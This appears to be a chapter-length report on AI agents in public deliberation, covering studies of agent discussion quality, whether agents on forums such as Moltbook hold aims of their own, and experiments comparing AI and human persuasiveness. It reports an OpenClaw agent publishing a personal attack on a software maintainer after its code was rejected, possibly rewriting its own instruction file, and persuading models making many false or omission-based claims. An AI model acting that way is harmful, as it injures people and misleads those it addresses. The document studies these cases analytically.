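The agents' discussions were about as good as people's and more uniform in quality, with a standard deviation in AQuA scores of about 0.13, against 0.43 for people. But the agents' DRI gain was less than a third of people's, and with the basic prompt it was not reliably different from zero. Their starting diversity was about a third of the human level, and even groups that mixed agents from different companies reached only about 9.5, roughly half the human level.

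Twelve topics are too few for a precise estimate of the DRI gains. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents and from 0.026 to 0.196 for the people. The agents' gain was largest, at about 0.24, on whether to replace a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that discussion among agents works better on concrete local questions than on ethically contested ones. This is plausible, but no result for a single topic remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

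In the transcripts, agents acknowledged each other's points and built elaborate policy packages together. They rarely defended incompatible positions. Flechtner suggests that models trained on overlapping text may start with the meta-consensus that people have to construct. If so, the gain was small partly because the agents had little room to improve. They would have had almost nothing to deliberate about, so the result would be weaker evidence of what they could do in a real disagreement.

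### Giving the agents different views

Flechtner tried to create such disagreement in a pilot experiment. For three of the assemblies, Flechtner sorted people's pre-assembly answers into five clusters per topic and had a language model write a profile of the values in each cluster. Each of the five agents in a group received one profile. One Fremantle profile, for instance, described people who saw the old timber bridge as irreplaceable heritage and opposed any widening. Across 60 discussions with two models, starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but DRI did not improve.

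Flechtner then separated agreement on considerations from agreement on preferences. In the human assemblies on these topics, agreement rose by 0.077 on considerations and by 0.104 on preferences. Among the agents, it rose by 0.066 on considerations and hardly changed on preferences (−0.008). Flechtner calls this a reversal of the human pattern and infers that the agents tend to adjust their considerations to match their preferences.

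The figures support only a limited conclusion. The agents converged on considerations almost as much as people did, but their preferences did not follow. A simple explanation is that the instructions told each agent to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the surveys and the discussion, so an agent that kept its ranking was following instructions. The profiles also distorted the balance of opinion. On energy policy, one profile represented a single participant and another represented fourteen, yet each had one agent. The pilot does show that an organiser can't produce human-style deliberation just by giving agents opposing views.

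### Whether the agents respond to each other

Jang and colleagues tested this more directly with newer models, including GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5. They put three agents on each side of a question, such as whether environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties or voluntary efforts. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds, and a private survey after every round recorded which side it was on. Between 35 and 50 percent of agents changed sides by the end.

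The researchers then repeated the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent spoke as often as before but saw only its own earlier turns. With five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same split as in the real debates, so most of the apparent persuasion had not required other agents' arguments. Asking the survey question again without any discussion changed 16 percent of answers. The other agents did have a small effect, mainly on the question about penalties, the only one on which the agents were fairly evenly divided at the start.

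Adding a single line that restated an agent's starting position made much more difference. With this reminder, far fewer agents changed sides in all six models. A similar reminder could have held down the DRI gains in Flechtner's study, where the second survey showed each agent its own earlier ratings and rankings.

Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 people who had answered the first survey for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. The researchers suggest using such simulations to bring out arguments and perspectives rather than to predict what a real public would conclude.

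### Whether the tests were fair

The models Flechtner tested date from late 2025, and later ones may do better. Anyone can test them with DelibSim, the simulation software that *Can LLMs deliberate?* releases as an open benchmark. Jang and colleagues' study suggests that newer models still respond little to one another, but it counted how often models changed sides instead of measuring DRI, and it ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off.

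An earlier comparison gives little reason to expect each new release to do better than the last. In 2025, Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave DRI surveys from 24 assembly cases to 54 models and compared their results with those of 526 assembly participants. The participants averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, according to Flechtner, and the participants did better in 19 of the 24 cases. However, they consistently outperformed only 23 of the models, while the other 31 did about as well as participants on average. The latest reasoning models were not systematically better than models without reasoning. The participants had one advantage, since they had been through the deliberation and the models had not seen a transcript of it.

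The agents in the 1,980 runs also had very little time. Each spoke twice, whereas assemblies often meet for several days, hear experts and work with facilitators. Niemeyer and colleagues found that group building made the biggest difference to DRI, especially when participants began by working out their own rules for discussion. The agents got only a paragraph of instructions. A fairer test would give them evidence to read, more rounds and a chance to set their own rules, though Jang and colleagues' results suggest that extra rounds alone might only give each agent more time to shift its position independently of the others.

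Another objection concerns temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Flechtner set it to zero so that others could reproduce the runs. At zero, a model always picks its most likely next word, so copies with the same prompt tend to answer alike. The design therefore caused some of the missing diversity, but it can't have caused all of it, because groups that mixed models from different companies also fell far short of the human level. Jang and colleagues ran their debates at a temperature of 1, and raising the temperature in their opinion survey did not bring the agents' answers closer to the Korean public's.

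The hardest objection to answer is that these studies use human patterns as the standard of good reasoning. In the comparison of 54 models, a model scored well if its reasons and preferences lined up with those of the people in the same case. A model with a coherent but unusual view would score badly. Flechtner also counts it against the agents that their views moved slightly apart during discussion while people's moved together. Yet Niemeyer and colleagues agree that clarifying a disagreement is as valuable as seeking consensus. A group that starts out nearly unanimous might deliberate well by discovering where its members differ. The human standard is easier to defend when agents are meant to stand in for citizens, because then they are supposed to reason as those citizens would.

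Flechtner concludes that current models can serve as tools for people who deliberate but should not count as independent participants in the reasoning. Flechtner extends this doubt to systems such as the Habermas Machine, which acts as a mediator, and Habermolt, which uses delegate agents. The evidence supports that caution for groups made up only of agents. It is less informative about one agent in a forum of people, who bring their own diversity, and none of these experiments tested that situation.

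With the operator's help, a host could adapt the sealed monologue to test an agent. Two copies of the agent start from the same position on the bypass. One reads the residents' replies and the other sees only its own posts. After a week, both state privately which option they favour. The host would need to repeat this several times because answers drift anyway. If the two copies consistently favour the same option, the residents are not influencing the agent. If they differ, the replies have some effect, but the operator may still have told the agent to concede small points and never give up the bypass.

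## Finding out whose aims an agent pursues

An agent on a town forum may respond to every objection to a proposed bypass and still be there only because a construction firm wants the road. To know whose aim the agent is pursuing, the forum's host has to find out where that aim came from.

### Four sources of an aim

The most immediate source of an agent's aim is the current instruction. If a campaign worker types "answer the school-run objection tonight", the aim of that evening's post is hers. Another source is the operator's standing file, which the software loads at the start of every session. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, keeps an agent's personality and values in a file named SOUL.md. Training also gives a model dispositions, such as a habit of proposing compromises whatever the operator wants. Finally, the agent might have formed the aim itself.

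An AI agent that seems independent is often choosing only how to reach a goal someone else set. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most AI systems' end goals and leave the systems to work out sub-goals and plans, as when a self-driving car finds the route to a passenger's chosen destination. Humans and other natural agents also revise their end goals. An agent ordered to win support for the bypass might decide on its own to court the parents' association, but it would still be pursuing its operator's goal.

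Haidemariam, in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, argues the opposite, that agentic systems already form, maintain and revise goals by continually evaluating themselves. The argument is theoretical and does not require the systems to be conscious. Researchers could look for systems that revise their objectives, but such systems may only be revising sub-goals.

An experiment on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, shows how researchers can separate the effects of the standing file, SOUL.md, from those of training. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents there for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four agents differed from a control agent only in their SOUL.md. "Oracle", told to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged 9 words per contribution, while "Explainer" averaged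 261. "Contrarian" used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, three times as many as the control agent.

Another four agents had the same default file but ran on different models. They averaged between 96 and 216 words. Two of them posted only in the forum's general section, while the other two joined five or six communities. Since their files were identical, these differences probably came from the models.

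The experiment had only one agent per configuration and measured style and activity rather than goals. The message that woke the personality agents also told them to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which must have strengthened the file's effect.

### Tests for a self-formed aim

An aim is more likely to be the agent's own if it passes four tests:

1. It appears in no instruction. Instructions here include the standing file, the platform's guidance and any orders the agent has copied into its memory.
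2. It persists across settings. An agent that wants to protect the meadow should still care about it under another name, in another forum and with a different file.
3. It costs the agent something, such as upvotes, part of its budget or progress on the task its operator set.
4. It changes in response to reasons. A good objection should move the agent more than a bad one of the same length and tone.

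A disposition left by training can pass the first three tests. For example, a model may stay polite without being told to, in every forum, even where rudeness would win more upvotes. Openness to reasons is therefore the most informative test, but it has to be balanced against persistence, because an agent that gives up its aim at the first objection may just be agreeable. The test of what an agent will sacrifice for its aim is also hard to interpret. Butlin and Viebahn doubt that anything can be bad for current systems, so a researcher can measure what an agent gives up without knowing whether the loss is bad for the agent.

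Outsiders usually cannot apply the first test. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, point out that for any post an agent writes, a hidden instruction could have produced the same words at the same time. A better detector would not solve this, because the post does not contain the evidence. They allow a partial exception when an agent comments on a news event sooner than a person could have written and sent an instruction. Nobody is likely to have dictated that comment, but the operator may have told the agent weeks earlier to comment on such news.

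A host can learn more than an outside observer by asking for the agent's files, which may show that seemingly spontaneous behaviour was prescribed. For instance, *Is this machine playing?* (2026) prints a persona file that includes the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Someone who watched that agent wander off to explore, but hadn't seen the file, might think it had an interest of its own.

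### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and started debating their own consciousness. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) classed 31 percent of the posts it studied as reflections on sentience, autonomy and existence. To many people who saw screenshots of the posts, the agents appeared to have developed these concerns on their own.

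There were more ordinary explanations. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and Moltbook's guidance suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that Moltbook agents worked more like programmable personas than independent actors, though some operators may have given them a lot of freedom. One busy agent, eudaemon_0, wrote mostly about how agents could trust one another. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), the agent's job for its user was to build a security tool for communication between agents.

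People could also bypass the agents on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity people had prompted directly.

The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a schedule on which an agent wakes, reads the forum and decides whether to post. On Moltbook, the interval was typically four hours or more. An operator who tells an agent to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured how irregular each agent's posting was with the coefficient of variation:

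*coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap*

If an agent's gaps between posts are 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours, the mean is 4.25 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.1. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 8.1, so the coefficient is about 1.35. Li classified agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Li excluded comments because agents could respond to a mention at any time.

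Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced, with the rest in between.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, with a coefficient of 0.88. Li could not classify the accounts that started the other two themes by timing, but one of these themes, agents' talk of "my human", echoed a phrase in Moltbook's guidance.

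This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because clearly autonomous agents were rare. Four classifiable agents picked at random would have had about a 51 percent chance (0.847⁴) of including none from the autonomous group. The finding does undermine the headlines, which could be true only if at least one trend had started with such an agent, but it does not show that scheduled agents were less likely than others to start a trend.

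Li also examined what happened after a security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. Li puts the outage at 44 hours, but the times the paper gives for the breach and the restart are almost 68 hours apart. Afterwards, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Anti-human content fell from 0.43 percent of posts before the breach to 0.06 percent after the restart. Li takes both results as signs of human involvement.

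However, the paper is inconsistent about the order in which agents returned. Elsewhere, Li reports that 47.9 percent of authors looked autonomous in the days after the restart and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before people did. The reset also affected every agent, so a quick return may show only that an operator was paying attention.

Even a perfect timing method would show whether an agent runs on a schedule, not whether it formed its own aims. An agent that a property developer has set to praise the bypass every four hours would score close to zero and count as autonomous. Scripts can be even more precise. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in Li's first ten days of data, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. The 15.3 percent therefore estimates the share of classifiable agents that ran on a schedule, and anywhere from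 none to all of those could have had aims of their own.

### How little the agents changed one another

If Moltbook's agents had been forming aims through discussion, their posts should have changed in response to what others wrote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found hardly any such change. Individual agents ignored community feedback and did not adapt to the agents they interacted with. Their posts seemed to depend on each agent's model or initial prompt.

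*Agents in the Wild* claims that governance and organised religion emerged spontaneously on the forum within five days, but also calls the interaction there hollow. Only 4.1 percent of it was reciprocal, and the agents that talked most about consciousness interacted least with others.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. They report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. The content of the posts also drifted away from the agents' declared personas, which might look like agents moving beyond their instructions.

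But the posts had matched the personas barely more often than chance. Feng and colleagues set their threshold for a match so that 5 percent of random pairings would pass, and only 5.8 percent of posts did. A declared persona is also not the same as the operator's private file. More than half of the posts in the dataset were standardised messages for trading a token, and an agent that posted them was more likely following an unpublished instruction than pursuing a new interest.

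An agent that posts more because a post was popular has responded to its surroundings, but an upvote is only a reward and gives the agent no reason to pursue its aim. To apply the fourth test, researchers would need to vary the quality of the objections while holding their popularity constant, which none of these studies did.

### Preferences and runs without a task

Laboratory studies can test a model without an operator's instructions, which makes it easier to see what aims it acquired in training. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The choices fitted a consistent ranking surprisingly well, and larger models were more consistent. Nobody had instructed the models to hold these rankings, so they are some of the best evidence that models have preferences no operator assigned.

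Critics question whether such preferences are stable enough to attribute to a model. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested models' apparent cultural values and found that the results varied greatly with question format. A preference that disappears with rewording fails the test of persistence. If it survives, the simplest explanation is still that it is a disposition left by training. To show that the model formed the preference itself, researchers would also have to show that the model acts on it even when it has to give something up, and revises it for good reasons.

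In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents neither a task nor an operator's goal. Across 18 runs with six models, some agents took up multi-step projects, while others investigated their own thinking or wrote about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every run, as one would expect if training had determined what they do without instructions.

Agents' own accounts of their aims don't help much in finding out whose aims they pursue. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), six participants passed questions about Moltbook to their agents. One agent replied that it had written about "what I chose versus what was given to me". It may have been right, but the default file encourages agents to have opinions, so an agent that had chosen nothing could have written the same sentence.

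### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

The best-known possible case of an agent pursuing an aim that nobody assigned it began with a dispute over code. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected a change proposed by an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun because the project required that a human understand any new code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking his character, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

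The operator later came forward anonymously with a statement, which Shambaugh published on The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. The operator supervised the agent day to day mostly with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported complaints about the post, the operator told it to "act more professional" but kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

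Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh did not have the agent's full logs, and he notes that the operator had reason to play down their part. He puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human pretended to be an agent. *No One to Blame* (2026) likewise finds that neither the operator nor observers could determine why the agent wrote the attack.

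The agent's activity records narrow the possibilities a little. According to The Shamblog, the agent published the hostile post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity at regular intervals through the day and night. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running autonomously at the time. He also recognises that this evidence has the same limitation as Li's method, because the operator could have started the session by instructing the agent to hit back at anyone who stood in its way.

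The SOUL.md that the operator shared described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It contained no order to attack anyone, and one of its few rules was "Don't be an asshole." An agent that was trying to get code accepted and had instructions to push back could have written the post to further its operator's aim.

The post therefore passes the first test only as an act. The aim of contributing code came from the operator, and the combativeness was in the file. The agent also showed little sign of persistence, since it later apologised and attacked nobody else. It might have apologised in response to reasons, but it might equally have done so because the operator rebuked it or because it had been trained to apologise when people complain.

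The case is harder to classify because the file ended with an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech were added or changed. Some of the text reads like a person's writing and some like a model's. If the agent added "Don't stand down" after a week of arguments with maintainers, the standing file was no longer purely the operator's, and the line was an instruction from the agent to its later self.

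The current version of an agent's instruction file shows which instructions the agent has, but only earlier versions and session logs can show who wrote them and what prompted each change. Shambaugh therefore asked for the file's full history, and a forum host should do the same. An operator can also prevent the agent from changing the file by making it read-only, as Wilson and colleagues did in their experiment.

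### What makes an aim one's own

If applied strictly, the first test would disqualify people too. A resident who wants to save the meadow may have learned to love it from her father, and she may defend it with arguments from a pressure group's leaflet. Nobody concludes that the aim is her father's. Likewise, an agent's aim doesn't belong to somebody else merely because training or a file caused it.

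The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes an addict who takes a drug but wishes his craving did not move him to take it. He has the craving but does not identify with it the way he would with a desire he wanted to act on. On this view, the resident's wish to save the meadow is her own if she reflects on it and wants it to guide her. An agent can write that it endorses its aim, but the endorsement may come from the same file as the aim.

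Alfred Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that for people, too, endorsing an aim is not enough to make it their own. He imagines Beth, a relaxed philosopher whose university secretly has her brainwashed into sharing the values of Ann, a colleague who works all the time. Beth wakes up devoted to her work and approves of this devotion when she reflects on it. Ann developed her values over years, while Beth acquired hers overnight through a process that bypassed her judgement. If this difference matters, two agents with identical aims could differ in whether the aims are their own.

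Training resembles Beth's brainwashing in that developers instil dispositions without asking, but unlike Beth, an untrained model has no earlier values to override. In this respect, it is more like a small child, who acquires values long before she can assess them. People generally accept those values as hers if she can later examine them and drop the ones she finds mistaken. The test of openness to reasons therefore applies here too, which is why the origin of an aim is informative but not decisive. This also fits van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's requirement that an agent's own learning should shape what it does later.

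Suppose the campaign's agent reads a month of objections, concludes that the bypass is a mistake and begins to argue for a bus lane, even though it loses the campaign's approval by doing so. That would be much better evidence of a self-formed aim than anything from Moltbook. The campaign could still restore the old file overnight, and the agent would argue for the bypass again. A philosopher who thinks ownership requires lasting control over one's aims would say that the bus lane was never the agent's own aim. Another could reply that Beth's old values were her own even though she later lost them overnight.

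## Measuring whether an agent persuades better than people

An agent can change residents' minds about a bypass whether or not its aim is its own. To judge how much this matters, a host needs to know how much the agent changes their opinions and whether a person arguing the same side would have changed them as much. Most of the research is on overt persuasion, meaning conversations openly devoted to arguing a position.

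### How a sound test works

Imagine that 600 residents rate their support for the bypass from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to a text conversation with the agent, with a human campaigner or with a chatbot that talks only about gardening. Afterwards they rate the bypass again. Average support starts at 40 in every group and ends at 52 after talking to the agent, 48 after the campaigner and 43 after the gardening chatbot. The calculation is:

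*persuasive effect = average change after persuasion − average change after the neutral conversation*

The agent's effect is 9 points and the campaigner's is 5, so the agent leads by 4.

Some studies skip the two ratings and ask people how convincing they found a message. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can come to view a message more favourably without changing their attitude to its subject. A resident may admire a well-written post about the bypass and still oppose the road.

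Without random assignment, residents who were already wavering might be more likely to choose the agent, and it would get credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Dropouts can cause the same problem even with random assignment. If opponents of the bypass get fed up with the agent and leave before the second rating, the agent will look more persuasive than it was.

The neutral conversation is necessary because answers shift a little even when nobody is arguing. Without the gardening chatbot, researchers would put the agent's effect at 12 points and the campaigner's at 8. The agent's lead would still be 4 points, but it would look 1.5 times as persuasive as the campaigner instead of the correct 1.8.

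Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that earlier studies may have exaggerated AI's persuasive advantage by comparing it with people who had no reason to try hard. They therefore paid their human persuaders for success. Researchers also need to ask participants for their views again weeks or months later, since a rating taken minutes after a conversation may reflect an argument that people will soon forget.

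### From parity to a lead

Early comparisons found little difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, from a search that ended in May 2025. Results were expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. The pooled value was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If residents' ratings of the bypass had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be a difference of half a point.

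This average covers very different tests. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and two measured only how effective people thought a message was. When Hölbling and colleagues controlled for the model and the topic, conversations did better than single messages, but they warn that twelve comparisons are too few for much confidence in that analysis.

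Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared conversations with static messages as part of a project with more than 91,000 conversations between UK adults and 19 models. Talking with GPT-4o changed people's views 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 percent. A finding that AI and people are equally persuasive, when it comes from studies of mostly single messages, is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive an agent is when it can reply.

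A study published in *Nature* in December 2025 tested such conversations during real election campaigns. In the US, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that voters there who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

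The chatbots moved voters more than political advertisements typically do, but the advertising figures come from other studies of earlier elections. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether a volunteer with the same instructions and the same few minutes would have done as well. Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, even though they were instructed to be factual.

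Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees a clear trend in the research, from models that matched ordinary people to models that beat the best persuaders researchers can find. But the tests have changed too. Hölbling and colleagues point out that newer studies more often use conversations, which may explain part of the trend. The human opponents have also become stronger, which should have made it harder for the models to pull ahead.

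### Five groups of human opponents

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the strongest human persuaders tested so far. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, each with a human persuader, an AI system or, in the control group, a chatbot that did not discuss politics.

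The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policy proposals. Participants rated a proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, talked with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI systems ran on six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

The weakest opponents were 132 randomly chosen crowd workers. Another 87 were selected through a three-week, four-round tournament of 1,154 crowd workers. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy proposals to use and did about eight hours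 of paid research. They could also win a prize of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. After coaching, 43 of them returned for the second experiment.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
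| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (study-by-study model) |

The first four leads come from a model that pools the three experiments and compares every group with the AI's overall effect of about 13 points. The last lead comes from a model that estimates the AI's effect separately in each experiment. In that model, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 6.0 points instead of 4.6, presumably because the AI did better in the debaters' experiment than overall. The pooled figure is more useful for comparing the groups with one another, and the study-by-study figure is more useful for judging the effect of coaching. The AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is statistically significant in both models.

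The AI's lead over random crowd workers was almost twice as large as its lead over elite debaters. Both models account for the fact that conversations with the same persuader tend to be similar. Treating the debaters' 1,030 conversations as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

Because averages could hide a few people who persuade better than the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, exceeded the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. This method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which could conceal an outlier. Without that adjustment, three people appeared significantly better than the AI, but about 16 such results would be expected by chance.

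The AI was ahead on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially supported the proposal less. It led by 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial support and by 3.7 at the 75th.

Dropouts do not explain the AI's lead. In each of the four experiments, at most 5 percent of participants left before the final measurement. In the first two, people were somewhat less likely to leave the AI and control conversations than the human ones. The researchers recalculated the results assuming that this difference had favored the AI as much as possible, and the AI was still more persuasive.

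### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with software built around the AI that had beaten the debaters. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and look through their own earlier conversations, which showed how far each participant's opinion had moved. At any point in a conversation, they could see what the AI would have written in their place.

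After coaching, the debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have changed how persuasive they were. In the study-by-study model, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

Making the AI's messages shorter and slower worked much better. Normally it replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the uncoached debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. In the second experiment, the researchers had some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed each reply by around a minute and a half. The difference between these systems and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

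The limit changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The limit also made the AI seem more human to participants, which might have helped it persuade them, though not enough to offset the loss.

The chat software restricted the human persuaders in ways that a forum would not. It disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner on a town forum can paste in a paragraph she wrote last week or spend an evening on her answer. A host who wants to reduce an agent's advantage could still limit how much and how fast it posts. The limit would have to apply to all its conversations combined, because an agent that sends short, slow messages to five hundred residents at once still writes far more than any neighbour.

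### The volume of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it fits into a conversation. They used software to extract every checkable claim, such as a statistic or a statement about what a law requires, and look it up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically significant.

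Participants' ratings fit this explanation. With the slowed AI, their ratings of the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7.

These are associations, since nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The strongest evidence of causation comes from the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. Adapting the argument to the individual, which many people have feared most, added less than half a point on average. In the voter study, too, chatbots became far less persuasive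 when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

The debaters' results show that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because the debaters chose better ones or fitted them to what the other person had just written.

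It is also unclear why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. The difference matters to a host because a reader who finds the one relevant fact in a long list has weighed a reason, while a reader who is impressed by the list's length has not.

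Liu and colleagues suggest another mechanism. In their experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than people did, and this seemed to account for part of its advantage. This does not explain the results of the 2026 experiments, where the AI systems used fewer of these words than their human opponents.

### Claims that were false

Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly did not notice inaccurate claims, so an operator who persuades by making many claims would have little reason to worry about accuracy. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

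A model that makes more false claims is not necessarily more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of a Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims than a version told to use facts, but it was not significantly more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of asking for many facts. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. Waldron reports that David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 experiments and the voter study, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones.

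In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. A host therefore cannot assume that an agent will be less accurate than the campaigner it replaces.

Checking claims one at a time would catch only part of the problem. As Rand puts it, "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". An agent could post 37 true statements about lorries on Mill Street and never mention the meadow. In a private conversation, the other person would have to notice the omission alone, but on an open forum somebody else may point it out, unless the agent has already posted more than the residents have time to read.

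### Persuading well and reasoning well

The researchers chose which side the AI would argue and scored it by how much it changed people's opinions, not by whether the change was in the right direction, so these results don't show that it reasons better than a champion debater. Policy questions rarely have a correct answer against which to check the direction of change, so Liu and colleagues used quiz questions that did.

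In the main experiment, people answered ten two-choice questions for money. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader's task, set at random for each question, was to steer them towards the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned more when they succeeded.

| Quiz takers' accuracy | With Claude | With a human persuader |
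|---|---|---|
| When steered towards the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| When steered towards the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |
| Average of the two | 68.8% | 70.2% |

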